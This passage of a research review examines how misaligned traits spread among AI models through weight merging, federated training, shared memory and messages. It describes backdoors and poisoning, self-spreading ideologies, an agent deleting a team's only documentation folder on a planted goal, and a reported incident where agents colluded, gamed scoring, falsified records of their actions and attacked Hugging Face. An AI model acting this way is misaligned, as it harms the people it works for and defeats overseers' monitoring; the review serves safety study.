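| 90% | 90 | 78 | 77 | 89 |
| 80% | 80 | 62 | 45 | 91 |
| 70% | 70 | 37 | 19 | 83 |
| 60% | 60 | 10 | 5 | 96 |
| 50% | 50 | 1 | 1 | 95 |

Misalignment began to fall with the first dilution, fell fastest as the adapter's share dropped from 90 to 60 per cent, and was almost gone at an equal mix.

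In the last column, one parent was trained on bad medical advice and the other on risky financial advice. An equal mix kept half of each parent's change. Half of one such change produced almost no broad misalignment when merged with a benign model, but the two halves together produced nearly all of it. The disposition is therefore probably still in the weights of a half-diluted model, even though behavioural tests no longer detect it.

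*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* suggests why different harmful training leads to the same disposition. In the same Qwen model, harmful training in four unrelated fields shared a small set of directions in the model's internal activity, which existed before the training. Suppressing these directions during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to the original model caused misalignment, which rose to as much as 45.4 per cent as they were added more strongly. The result fits Rahamim and colleagues' finding that an update survives merging better if the base model was already close to it, though this experiment did not involve merging.

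Merging reduced the narrow trait less than the broad one. When the adapter trained on bad medical advice made up 60 per cent of the Qwen merge, 37 per cent of the bad medical advice remained, but only 10 per cent of the broad misalignment. Zhou and Rodolà tested four adapters at seven mixing weights and found a significant difference in this direction in 22 of 28 cases and none in the other direction. A developer who merges a suspicious model with a benign one and tests the result with general questions could conclude that it is safe when it still gives harmful medical advice.

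The dilution needed to remove a trait also depends on the trait and the partner. When a random adapter made up 25 per cent of the merge, the Qwen adapter trained on medical advice kept 38 per cent of its broad misalignment, while the one trained on financial advice kept 87 per cent. When Zhou and Rodolà did not rescale the partner, a strongly aligned adapter with a 10 per cent share removed both the broad and the narrow trait from Llama models. The nominal mixing weight can therefore be a poor guide to a parent's influence, because a parent whose weights have changed more has a larger effect on the merge.

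The merging method also affected how much misalignment survived. When the Qwen adapter's share was 90 per cent, plain averaging kept 85 per cent of the broad misalignment, while TIES kept 48 per cent. Kozodoi and colleagues, however, found that refusals survived better under TIES than under plain averaging. One possible reason for the difference is that TIES favours the parent with the larger weight changes, and rescaling removed any such advantage in Zhou and Rodolà's experiment.

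The step in which TIES discards small changes is unlikely to be the main cause. When Zhou and Rodolà kept only the largest quarter of the unmerged Qwen adapter's changes, 74 per cent of the broad misalignment survived. None of it survived when they kept a random quarter instead.

They also tested whether merging can produce an ability that both parents largely lack. They used *activation oracles*, adapters that answer questions about another model's internal activity. One parent had learned to classify a model's internal activity and the other to answer questions about the model's instructions. The test was to recover a secret word that another model had learned to conceal, which no oracle had been trained to do. Neither parent succeeded in more than 9.5 per cent of attempts. The best merge succeeded in 12.6 per cent, and an adapter trained on both tasks succeeded in 23.7 per cent.

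Joint training changed the weights mostly in directions that no weighted combination of the two parents could reach. In the genetic theory, exchange can create a harmful combination by bringing two parts together intact. This result suggests that averaging is much worse at this, though it comes from a single ability and might not hold for a scheme whose parts work independently.

### Deviating participants in federated learning

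*Federated learning* pools updates from many participants, who each train a copy of the same model on their own data. A coordinator averages their weight changes in each round. Researchers have long studied what happens when some participants send harmful changes.

In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) varied the proportion of participants who used harmful examples to train a shared 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The honest participants used ordinary conversations. The researchers then gave the shared model harmful requests and scored the safety of its answers in several ways.

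| Harmful participants | Safety score from a language-model judge | Safety score from matching forbidden patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.8 | 90.8 |
| 20% | 20.8 | 60.8 |
| 30% | 14.8 | 51.7 |
| 40% | 7.3 | 43.3 |
| 50% | 7.7 | 45.8 |

The first 20 per cent caused most of the damage, lowering the judge's score by 55 points. Going from 20 to 50 per cent lowered it by only 13 more. The pattern is similar on the other measure, although the damage looks much smaller.

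A harmful minority dominated here, whereas in Zhou and Rodolà's merges a benign adapter with less than half the weight removed almost all broad misalignment. The repeated rounds of federated training may explain the difference. Harmful participants train against refusals in every round, and ordinary conversations contain few harmful requests, so honest participants may do little to restore refusals. In a single merge, this effect cannot accumulate. Zhou and Rodolà's benign adapter was also as large as the misaligned one, and mixing it in directly reduced the misaligned adapter's changes.

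*Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (2024) likewise found that participants with unaligned data could seriously damage the safety of a shared model. It recommends that the coordinator repair the damage afterwards by fine-tuning on safe examples, because harmful and honest updates are hard to tell apart. Tao and colleagues, however, found that the two kinds of update had visibly different patterns. They propose filtering out harmful updates before averaging, using a simple classifier trained on labelled examples of both kinds. The filtering has to happen before averaging because the coordinator cannot reject an individual participant's contribution afterwards.

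Earlier experiments followed what happens after the deviating participant leaves. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), a participant that only trained on altered data for one round failed to plant a backdoor, because averaging diluted its update. An update designed to survive averaging planted a backdoor that worked almost perfectly at first and then faded. Even a fairly weak backdoor lasted more than 20 rounds.

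*Neurotoxin* (2022) attributes the fading to later updates from honest participants, which may happen to reverse the weight changes that the behaviour needs. If each round had a 5 per cent chance of reversing them, a planted behaviour would survive 20 rounds about 36 per cent of the time and 200 rounds about 0.004 per cent of the time.

Some planted behaviours last much longer than that. *BackFed* (2025) tested two small language models, with attackers controlling 10 per cent of the participants in training for 200 rounds. With one type of attack, the backdoor still worked more than 95 per cent of the time 200 rounds after the attackers stopped.

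Fading also shows a limit of the concept of fixation. Fixation is permanent in the Wright–Fisher model, but in federated learning, ordinary training can erase a planted behaviour even after all participants have begun a round with weights that contain it.

### From a single merge to a population

In most of the merging results, averaging weakens traits that only a minority of the parents have, measured by their weight in the merge if not by their number. Strong refusals were such a trait in Hammoud and colleagues' merges of three models, as was the backdoor in Arora and colleagues' experiments. Merging is therefore no more likely to remove a defecting trait than a safeguard against one.

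Whether someone designed the trait to survive also matters. A goal that changes by accident is more like the altered training data that failed in the 2018 experiment than the planted behaviours that lasted. However, if developers merge models repeatedly, the accidental traits that remain will be those that happen to survive merging well, so selection could produce persistent traits that nobody designed. This is conjecture, because none of these experiments merged misaligned models over many generations.

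Each experiment measured how strongly a trait showed in one merged or shared model, not whether the trait would reach fixation. To estimate the trait's chance of taking over a population, we would also need to know how often developers merge models, which models they combine, and which of the parents and offspring they keep running.

Zhou and Rodolà's figures allow a rough calculation for one lineage. Suppose a broadly misaligned Qwen model merges once per generation with an ordinary partner that contributes 10 per cent, and that only the total share of the original adapter matters. After five merges, that share is 59 per cent, and about a tenth of the broad misalignment remains. After seven, the share is 48 per cent, and tests find almost no broad misalignment.

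Up to that point, an operator who discards misaligned models can select against the trait. After that, dilution has removed the visible behaviour the operator would select against, so the trait is nearly neutral even though almost half of the original change is still in the weights.

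## Experiments in which agents share memories, messages or training data

Averaging weights dilutes a rare trait, but agents can pass a note to one another word for word. Several experiments from 2026 measure how often agents that read such a note adopt its contents.

### Ideas that ask to be passed on

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, tested ideas that behave like mobile genetic elements, because the agents that adopt them also spread them. In the first of two settings, six coding agents worked on a shared project. The researchers put an idea into one agent's standing instructions and allowed that agent only to send messages. Before the session ended, they told the other agents that their context was about to disappear and gave them a last chance to write to their memory files. They counted an agent as a new carrier only if its file clearly advocated the idea.

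The second setting was a chain. A carrier met a new agent, and the two could exchange messages for ten turns each. Both then lost their context, so the idea could survive only in files. Each new carrier then met further agents. This simplifies a large network in which agents meet briefly and an idea has to survive many such steps.

The researchers used a language model to develop ideas that spread well, instead of waiting for them to arise by themselves. The model wrote candidates, the researchers measured how well each one spread, and the model then revised the best ones, usually over about nine to 14 generations. Because the ideas they went on to study had been selected for transfer, their rates of spread show what a well-adapted idea can achieve, but are little evidence of how well a note that an agent writes by accident would spread.

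In the coding team, harmless ideas such as devotion to whales spread among agents running on a wide range of models. An ideology of AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 or Qwen 3.5, but not among those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Few agents adopted any idea when the first carrier could reach only one teammate and the idea had to spread to the rest through that teammate.

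Adopting the ideology could change what agents did. In one trial with Gemini 3 Flash, they stopped programming, wrote manifestos and altered shared files so that the ideology would persist. This was also the only one of 20 trials in which agents probed the cloud service that hosted them.

### How many agents a carrier has to meet

The chain experiments allow a rough comparison with the threshold for traits that promote their own transfer. In these experiments, the ideas were instructions to take a specific action, such as creating a file containing an advertisement. Each agent could edit an instruction file that it loaded at every start. The table shows the outcomes of transmission attempts, grouped by where the carrier had stored the idea.

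| Carrier | Share of later carriers | New agent adopted the idea | Carrier failed to pass it on | New agent did not adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First carrier | – | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Later carrier, idea in instruction file | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Later carrier, idea only in other files | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Where an agent saved the idea strongly affected whether the agent passed it on. Agents that saved it outside the instruction file often overlooked or dismissed it when they next started, so most never mentioned it to anyone.

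Papadopoulos and colleagues give the rule of thumb that if an idea converts each new agent with probability p, it tends to spread exponentially once carriers meet more than 1/p agents. The weighted average of p for later carriers in the table is about 50 per cent, so each carrier would have to meet more than two agents.

That rule counts only new carriers. If the existing carrier also keeps the idea, the growth condition is (1 − c)(1 + b)(1 − m) > 1, where c is the fraction by which the idea reduces a carrier's copies, b is the number of new carriers per existing carrier and m is the share of carriers that lose the idea. With one meeting per generation, b is about 0.5, and the idea spreads unless reduced copying and the loss of the idea together eliminate more than a third of carriers per generation. We cannot determine from the experiment whether losses would be that high, because the researchers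 decided who met whom and no carrier left fewer copies as a result of neglecting its work.

The value of b also depends on the mix of agents. If only one in five agents that a carrier meets is susceptible, b falls to 0.1, and removing about 9 per cent of carriers per generation is enough to stop the spread, even if the idea does not put its carriers at a disadvantage.

### What survives retelling

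Ideologies were harder to preserve than instructions for a single action. Papadopoulos and colleagues followed ideologies for up to ten meetings and questioned the agents carrying them along the way to see what they still believed. In some chains the ideology faded even though the share of agents that passed something on stayed the same.

One idea began as a call for AI rights and ended as a custom of treating the next agent as real and recording that it had existed. Another was at first about the dominance of the United States and its technology, but later agents that carried it said only that they depended on the computer system they were running on.

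The request to pass the idea on outlasted the idea's content, as in the theoretical example of a corrective note. Agents caused this just by retelling the message in their own words, which often made it easier for them to accept. They also blended it with their default instructions to be helpful and direct.

The ideologies that lasted longest avoided this because they contained instructions for carriers to copy the text word for word, which kept the parts together.

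### Harmful ideas and warned readers

Unlike a gene spreading through yeast, a harmful idea has to get past each new agent's refusal training. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed on harmless ideologies in the chain but never a harmful one. In the growth condition, an idea's harmfulness mainly lowers b, because fewer of the agents that hear it adopt it. It need not affect how often operators copy the agents that do.

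Refusal depended on the content as well as the model. GPT-5.4 rejected the idea of AI supremacy in the coding team but was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5 to the action instructions in the chain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not spread those instructions. When the researchers put one into its instruction file, it deleted the text and warned the agent it was talking to. More capable models tended to resist better, but capability alone predicted resistance poorly.

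Many of the ideas were expressed in the language of consciousness, continuity and science fiction. When the researchers had a model remove this language, harmful ideas usually lost more of their ability to spread than harmless ones. The researchers suggest that the language may make a harmful ideology more acceptable. That would be a form of hitchhiking, in which content that models readily pass on carries content they would otherwise refuse. The evidence is mixed, however, and one harmful ideology spread better in the chain without this language.

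Adding a one-paragraph warning to the new agents' instructions gave near-total protection. In it, the researchers described self-spreading ideas and told agents not to comply with requests to do something and pass it on. With this warning, none of the action instructions spread. The researchers also tried to select ideas that could overcome the warning, testing more than 150 candidates on Claude Haiku 4.5, but none spread beyond one agent.

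The warning works so well because the surviving ideas contained an explicit request to be passed on, which made them easy to recognize. Ideas without such a request died out when their carriers stopped spreading them. In many cases the warned agent also persuaded the carrier to delete the idea, so the warning both lowered b and raised m. Exchange between agents can therefore spread a cure as well as a defecting trait. The result might not hold for an idea that spreads without an explicit request, because the selection process was unlikely to produce such an idea.

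Ideas also had difficulty spreading where many messages competed for attention. The researchers built a small imitation of a social network for agents and tried to select posts that would spread from reader to reader. Some posts converted a first reader, but that reader's own posts mixed the idea with other topics and converted nobody. The researchers also searched posts on Moltbook, a public network for agents, and found no clear case of sustained spread.

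### A goal left for a later session

A misaligned goal can spread between agents even if no instruction tells them to pass it on. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with two sessions. In the first, a prompt gave an agent a misaligned goal that it lacked the permission or opportunity to carry out. In the second, an agent with an ordinary prompt received an unrelated task and the first agent's memory, and this agent was able to act on the goal.

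In one scenario, the first agent came to see a folder of documentation as a security threat. It could not delete anything, so it left a note. The second agent read the note during a routine task and deleted the folder, which was the team's only copy.

Das and colleagues used 20 such scenarios and 11 models. They counted a success only if the first agent wrote the goal to memory and the second carried it out. The table gives success rates for the ten models they could test fully.

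| First agent's prompt | All scenarios | Clearly harmful actions | Actions undesirable in context | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the goal | 58% | 48% | 68% | 21 to 85% |
| Describes only values | 18% | 14% | 22% | 4 to 62% |

In the second row, the prompt described what the agent cared about and how it tended to behave. It included no goal and no instruction to save anything, so the agent had to come up with the goal and the idea of saving something itself. When the first agent had an ordinary prompt instead, no successor took the harmful action.

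For each model and scenario, Das and colleagues searched automatically for a prompt that produced the behaviour, then measured the success rate of the best one. The percentages are therefore not estimates of how often the behaviour would occur in practice, and differences between models partly reflect how hard it was to find such a prompt. The researchers claim only that transmission of this kind is possible.

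They also tested how long a goal lasts by running up to 100 unrelated sessions between the first agent and its successor, in ten combinations of model and scenario. In eight of these combinations, the sessions added many new notes to the memory, and in five of those eight the successor carried out the goal nearly as often after 100 sessions as at the start.

The three failures were the most harmful scenarios in this test. In one, an agent in the eleventh session recognized the note as malicious and wrote a warning beneath it. In another, the first agent to find the note checked it against the facts and flagged it. In the third, no agent objected, but the goal gradually lost its effect as other notes accumulated. Agents in the intervening sessions could add notes but not delete them, which made the harmful notes more likely to persist. An agent that could edit its memory might have removed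 them, though it might also have rewritten a less obvious one as a standing rule.

A successor running on a different and often stronger model could also inherit the goal. In one scenario, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the goal in one of eight runs when it wrote the note itself and in five of eight when the weaker GPT-5 Mini wrote it. In another, a note from Gemini 3.6 Flash raised the number of runs in which the goal was carried out from two to eight. In most such cases, the stronger model nearly always followed a note that the researchers planted, so it was less likely to write the goal down than to act on it. If a laboratory replaces a model but keeps its memory, the new model can acquire goals it would rarely have come up with itself.

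Restricting memory reduced transmission but did not end it.

These experiments do not give a value for b, because every session that loaded the memory could act on the same note without the goal being copied again. For a trait stored this way, the relevant population size is the number of separate memories. If 10,000 instances all load one memory, a note in it reaches all of them at once, although only some may act on it.

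Successors also tried to act in 32 per cent of runs that lacked the conditions for acting. These failed attempts could expose the trait if someone were watching for them.

### Errors that enter a shared store

Evaluators can introduce a trait into memory without anyone writing down a goal. *Memory Contagion* (2026) studied agents whose evaluators had a bias, such as a preference for long answers. The bias shaped the agents' work, the memory stored records of that work, and later agents that read the memory showed the bias too, even when the step that condenses experience into memory introduced no errors. A preference for long answers spread at a contamination rate of only 20 per cent. A bias towards authority did not spread in any of 15 controlled runs, so findings about one bias may not apply to another.

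An operator who saves the highest-rated work for other agents to learn from therefore also selects for whatever the rating wrongly rewards.

False beliefs behave similarly. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, built networks in which agents exchanged messages, kept private memories and searched a simulated web. A few agents promoted an invented claim in messages and web articles. The other agents could accept it, reject it or remain uncertain, and those that accepted it published articles supporting it. The researchers tested 540 claims, ranging from highly plausible to impossible, on ten models.

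Up to 96 per cent of the ordinary agents accepted the claims. When the researchers silenced the fabricators but left the existing articles and memories in place, acceptance hardly fell. Removing the agents that introduced a trait therefore does not by itself purge the trait, because it remains in other agents' memories and in the material they consult.

Much of the high acceptance could have come from agents reading the fabricators' articles directly, rather than from ordinary agents spreading the claims to one another. Every agent could search those articles from the first round, and acceptance stayed high in a version of the experiment in which ordinary agents never published anything. The difference matters to an operator because limiting contact between agents can stop an idea that passes from one to the next, but does little if they all read the same false article.

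Corrections aimed at the specific claim worked better than general advice to be careful. At best, the interventions cut acceptance from 84.4 per cent to 27.8 per cent. General advice worked much better against the self-spreading ideas, probably because they all contained a recognizable request to pass them on. An invented claim looks like any other claim, and the simulated web began with ordinary background pages, so an agent without outside knowledge had little reason to doubt the claim.

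An agent can drop a false belief when it sees better evidence, but a changed goal might be harder to correct this way because there may be no fact that contradicts it.

### Biases that readers cannot see

In the experiments described so far, a person who read the messages could in principle have found the trait. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested a bias that was not visible in the text. Some numbers make a language model more likely to name a certain animal as its favourite, although nothing obvious connects the two. For example, 613 made one model more likely to name lions. The researchers tried all three-digit numbers to find those with the strongest effects.

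The researchers then arranged six agents in a chain, where each agent talked only to its neighbours. The first had instructions to love the number and to spread that love. Afterwards, they asked each agent about its favourite animal. They discarded conversations that mentioned the target animal, which made up less than 1 per cent of the total.

Agents along the whole chain named the animal more often than before the conversation, but the effect shrank with each step away from the first agent. Conversations about random numbers also raised the rate, so part of the increase did not come from the chosen number. In a second test, the researchers used numbers that made the first agent more or less accurate on questions about common misconceptions, and this could affect the accuracy of other agents.

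The result resembles blending inheritance more than exact copying, because the bias weakened with each agent it reached. Unless something amplifies it, such a bias would become too weak to matter in a long chain. The main results come from a model with 7 billion parameters, and the researchers explicitly instructed the first agent to promote the number. Which number is associated with which animal also depends on the model, so an agent running on another model could adopt the preference for 613 and pass it on without acquiring a preference for lions.

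A related effect, *subliminal learning*, occurs during training. Weckbecker and colleagues describe it as a student model acquiring a teacher's bias by training on meaningless data from that teacher. Alex Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect, found it mainly when the teacher and student had the same base model.

A population of AI copies nearly always meets that condition. Two laboratories with unrelated models might exchange training data without passing on traits in this way, but a laboratory that trains a model on the output of its own earlier versions can pass them on.

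If transcripts can pass on a goal without showing it, a filter that removed every pooled transcript showing a changed goal might not stop the trait, because anything a carrier writes could pass it on, including correct proofs. However, the effect on the pooled model would probably be much weaker than in subliminal learning, where all the data come from a biased teacher, because a few carriers among thousands of agents would supply only a tiny share of the training data.

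Invisible transfer would also make a trait harder to remove once it had spread. *Subliminal Corruption* (2025) points out that such a failure may be impossible to trace to a single model. In that case, an operator who found the trait in several lineages could not tell which had passed it to the others, or which archived version was still free of it.

### Agents that improve faster by pooling experience

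Operators let agents share experience because it helps. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit in coding agents that rewrite the software around their language model, such as their tools and workflow, but leave the model's weights unchanged. In each round, two parent agents pooled records of their earlier changes, failed attempts and test results, and each used them to produce an improved successor.

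The researchers compared this with a system in which each agent learned only from its own records, so lineages could not learn from each other. Both systems produced the same number of agents. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, the best agent solved 71.0 per cent of tasks with sharing and 56.7 per cent without. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the figures were 88.3 and 68.3 per cent.

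The records of where each improvement arose show a pattern very like the Fisher–Muller effect. Weng and colleagues identified nine important new tools. With sharing, the best agent had eight of them, and five of these had come from different parents. Without sharing, the best agent had five. The other four had arisen in other lineages of the isolated population, so it could not obtain them. The best agent drew on 17 earlier agents with sharing and on nine without.

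Sharing also helped agents repair faults. The researchers inserted a bug into one agent's software and paired that agent with a relative without the bug. The pair needed 1.4 rounds on average to fix it, while an isolated agent needed five. Exchange offers the same rescue from Muller's ratchet, and here the partner could show the faulty agent what working software looked like.

The size of the benefit is somewhat uncertain. The main results are single scores without margins of error, and a full run on SWE-bench Verified cost about 13,000 dollars. The system with sharing also had its own rule for choosing parents, which favoured agents that scored well and solved different tasks from the others, so some of its lead may come from that rule. The fate of the nine tools is stronger evidence for the role of exchange, because it shows what was lost through isolation.

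*SkillClaw* (2026) extends the approach to agents that run in different places by collecting records of their sessions and using them to improve a shared set of skills. Including more agents provides more useful discoveries to combine, but it also means a single bad lesson can reach more of them.

The process that removed the bug would not necessarily remove a defecting trait. A bug makes the tests fail, so the agents had a reason to look for it and could tell when it was gone. If a change to an agent's software raised its score by exploiting a weakness in the tests, pooling would spread that change just as it spread the useful tools.

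### Carriers and non-carriers competing for copies

In most of the experiments with harmful traits, researchers plant a trait and follow it through a set number of sessions or meetings. Adopting the trait does not change how many successors an agent has. These experiments therefore measure how often a trait passes from one agent to another, which is only one part of what determines fixation.

Papadopoulos and colleagues came closer in a further test, in which versions of the same idea competed. They ran their four action instructions through 20 consecutive meetings, deleting every file except the instruction file after each meeting. All four were still spreading at the end. Two had changed little because altered versions kept dying out, while the other two had accumulated changes. When the researchers compared surviving versions in 50 new meetings each, some spread better than the original.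 But with 50 meetings and a success rate near one half, chance alone can shift a result by about 14 percentage points either way, and the best-scoring of several versions will tend to look better than it is.

In that test, selection acted on which version of the idea agents passed on, not on whether an operator preferred agents with the idea to agents without it. Weng and colleagues did select among agents, by having them compete to become parents, but they did not plant a defecting trait or look for one.

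An experiment could combine the two. Researchers would place a defecting trait in one of ten agents, let operators' scores decide which agents leave successors, and run the population many times with sharing and many times without. If the trait had no effect on the scores and could not promote its own transfer, it should take over in about one run in ten either way. If a different trait took over in 10 per cent of runs without sharing and 20 per cent with it, the researchers would need about 200 runs of each kind to detect the difference reliably. If each run cost as much as Weng and colleagues' runs did, all 400 would cost 5.2 million dollars on SWE-bench Verified or 600,000 dollars on Polyglot.

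## Observations of public model families and deployed agents

Exchange also happens outside experiments. Developers publish models built from other people's models, agents post on public forums, and in July 2026 more than a thousand OpenAI agents exchanged messages through a channel nobody intended them to have. Records of these events are good evidence that a channel exists and of what passes through it, but much weaker evidence of how likely a defecting trait is to take over, because nobody controlled which instances received the trait or ran the same population without exchange.

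### Family trees on Hugging Face

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped 1.86 million models on the public repository Hugging Face. They linked each model to any parent models its developer had recorded. A child model could be a fine-tuned version of its parent, a compressed copy, an adapter or a merge of several parents.

Merges were much rarer than the other kinds, although Laufer and colleagues give no percentage. So most recorded inheritance on Hugging Face has a single parent, which is the usual assumption in models of AI populations. Most lines are also short. Of the 191,072 links between a model and its fine-tuned child, only about 21 per cent continue a line that already had a grandparent, and about 6 per cent one that had a great-grandparent. A few lines reach nearly 40 generations.

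Some models have far more descendants than others. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 in the data. Eighteen were its direct children, and the other 128 all descended from two of these. A defecting trait in either of those two could have spread to dozens of models even without improving their performance, whereas the other sixteen had no descendants to inherit one.

Rare merging may still matter, since in theory very rare exchange has more influence in larger populations. But developers usually merge models that share a base, so the relevant population is one family rather than the whole repository. Laufer and colleagues expect that if merging becomes more popular, it could eventually connect nearly all models into one network. A trait would then have a path from almost any family to any other, though it might be lost along the way.

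The public family trees also omit exchange that nobody recorded. If a laboratory averages several internal versions of a model and publishes only the result, the published model appears as a founder with no parents, and any trait that survived the averaging can pass to every descendant. The trees therefore cannot be used to estimate how often laboratories merge models before release. They may also lack a link between families when a model in one is trained on output from another.

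### Traits that change in the same direction

Laufer and colleagues compared related models on traits such as licence, supported languages and task, using the labels and documentation that developers attach to their models. They did not test how the models behave, and they left merges out of this comparison.

Siblings, meaning models fine-tuned from the same parent, were more like each other than like their parent. Random mutation would produce the opposite. If each child changed ten of its parent's hundred traits at random, it would differ from its parent in ten traits and from a sibling in nearly twenty. Siblings can be closer to each other than to their parent only if they tend to change the same traits in the same way.

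Licences changed on 15 per cent of parent–child links, mostly from restrictive or commercial terms to more permissive ones. The licence of Google's Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, so it includes an instruction to spread itself, like the self-spreading notes in the agent experiments. Some developers ignored this requirement and changed the licence, most often to Apache 2.0 or MIT, two permissive licences that, unlike Gemma's, do not restrict what people may use a model for.

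This pattern does not show that selection favours permissive licences. Selection would mean that models with such licences leave more children, but Laufer and colleagues measured changes between parent and child, which correspond to mutation. Suppose the licence had a 15 per cent chance of changing at each generation and no change was ever reversed. After five generations, only 44 per cent of lines would still have the original licence, even if licences had no effect on the number of children.

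Counting children would not be enough to measure selection either. Restrictive licences often come with popular base models from large companies, so a model with such a licence could have many children because of its weights, and the licence would spread by hitchhiking.

A trait can also become common in many model families without passing between them. Laufer and colleagues found the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically" in the documentation of about 30 per cent of derivative models. The words appeared for fine-tuned models and adapters but not for merges or compressed copies, which suggests that fine-tuning software adds them. If an unwanted behaviour turned up in hundreds of model families, shared tools or training data would be as plausible an explanation as merging.

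### Attempts to spread text on Moltbook

Exchange through text is easier to trace because copies of a message often share wording. Papadopoulos and colleagues, who bred self-spreading ideas in the laboratory, also looked for such ideas on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They narrowed down an archive of 1.4 million posts up to 18 March 2026 in three steps.

| Step | Posts left |
|---|---|
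| Remove posts about a heavily advertised digital token | 700,000 |
| Keep posts with suspicious wording, such as requests to repost or to change an agent's standing instructions | 35,000 |
| Keep posts that a language model judged to be real attempts to spread something | 2,000 |

About 400 accounts wrote the remaining posts. To find out whether other agents had passed the ideas on, the researchers looked for posts with the same links or unusual names, the same ten-word sequences, or similar meanings. All three methods found essentially the same groups of posts.

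In each of these groups, which at first looked like successful spread, one account or a handful had written most of the posts. In one case, a post asked agents to write in a particular section of the site, save this rule in their memory and add the full invitation to all their future posts. Seven accounts, probably controlled by one person, posted it at the same regular rate. A few other agents complied, but they stopped soon after the seven did, and there was no sign that any of them had recruited anyone else.

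These ideas stopped spreading once their first carriers stopped posting, whereas a trait that sustains itself by transfer would have kept spreading. Each converted agent must therefore have converted fewer than one other on average, and apparently almost none. The seven accounts kept the invitation common only by posting it repeatedly. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that flooding such a site with a message may be easier than designing one that spreads by itself.

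The closest thing to an exception was "crustafarianism", a mock religion for agents. One account wrote most of the posts about it, but other accounts kept posting for a little while after that one slowed down. The religion was also popular with people, so human operators may have introduced some agents to it.

These failures do not show that self-spreading text is harmless. If 400 accounts had each made one independent attempt and all had failed, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as about 0.7 per cent. The real evidence is weaker because one person can run many accounts. The search could also have missed ideas that spread without the suspicious wording, or that agents saved in memory but never posted.

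### 1,200 agents on an unsanctioned message board

The most extensive record of exchange between agents comes from a security incident. In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, using tens of thousands of agents that were meant to work in isolation. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible to solve in the required way. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for one another in a software service they all used.

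The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through this improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They appear to have mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, so that they could get passing marks for impossible tasks.

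Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents were using the board. Many had found it by themselves, so its early growth does not measure how persuasive the messages were. A similar board had appeared about five hours earlier, but agents used it much less. Which channel becomes important may depend partly on chance and on who uses it first.

Some agents had far more influence than others. The one that became the main coordinator sent roughly 10 per cent of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work traceable to it. Agents also persuaded others to run experiments that were likely to ruin the recipients' chances of passing but would give the group useful information. Such behaviour can spread through messages even though it harms its carriers' test results, much as a mobile genetic element can spread while harming its host. But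 there is no evidence that agents that failed their tasks left fewer copies, so this harm may not have slowed the spread.

Exchange can also damage the evidence researchers need to trace it. Agents on the board shared ways to falsify the record of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of those whose transcripts METR reviewed used these methods. The falsifications found were all small tests, but the investigators could have missed a more skilful one. They also had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, which made errors in its analysis.

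### Why 90 per cent participation is not a fixation probability

More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began quickly joined in. This resembles a variant close to fixation, but we cannot infer the variant's selection coefficient or probability of fixation from it.

OpenAI decided how many agents to launch, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that it launched more because earlier ones had joined the attack. Since the plan spread by transfer between agents already running, its selection coefficient could have been positive, negative or zero.

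Estimating a fixation probability requires many comparable populations, and the incident involved only one. If such a plan took over in only one population in 20, we could still have observed that one. We are also more likely to hear about a population where a plan led to an attack than about one where agents ignored it.

It is also unclear what the agents would have done without the board. METR thinks that even long-running agents of similar ability could not have reached several of the group's intermediate goals alone. But it cautions that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents, and that measuring how difficult these goals were would take further experiments. Its transcripts came only from agents that had used the board, so they provide no comparison with the thousands that had not.

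The transcripts suggest that the board supplied mainly a plan and the means to carry it out. Many agents tried to cheat before they found the board, so they did not learn that from one another. They recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their peers. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same research model, which probably gave them similar inclinations. If so, exchange could not break up this combination of dispositions, because nearly every agent already had it.

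### A shared plan or an inherited trait

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. This misalignment would count as a defecting trait, rather than a plan for one run, only if later instances inherited it.

The board let the plan outlast individual agents. OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, and those that found the board during the attack joined very quickly. The agent that had started the board also gave its research notes to a newcomer with the same task, and the newcomer then became the main coordinator. This is inheritance through shared memory. If the messages were deleted or agents lost access to them, future instances would not inherit the plan unless something else had preserved it.

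The tendency to build such boards could have lasted longer, because it may have entered the weights. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents in training runs had begun leaving notes for one another in May. In early July, the company took offline the software installation they had been using. On 8 July, agents that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board existed found another way to communicate and created a new one.

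One explanation is that training rewarded agents that got help from the board, so the updated model became more likely to look for such a channel or create one. The habit would then have passed from messages into the weights through pooled updates, and every later instance would have inherited it. But the agents may have invented the idea again. The first agent to leave a note in May did so because it needed a file it could not reach, and in July many agents again had tasks they could not complete. METR also mentions a researcher's observation that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could have produced the same behaviour without influence from the earlier board.

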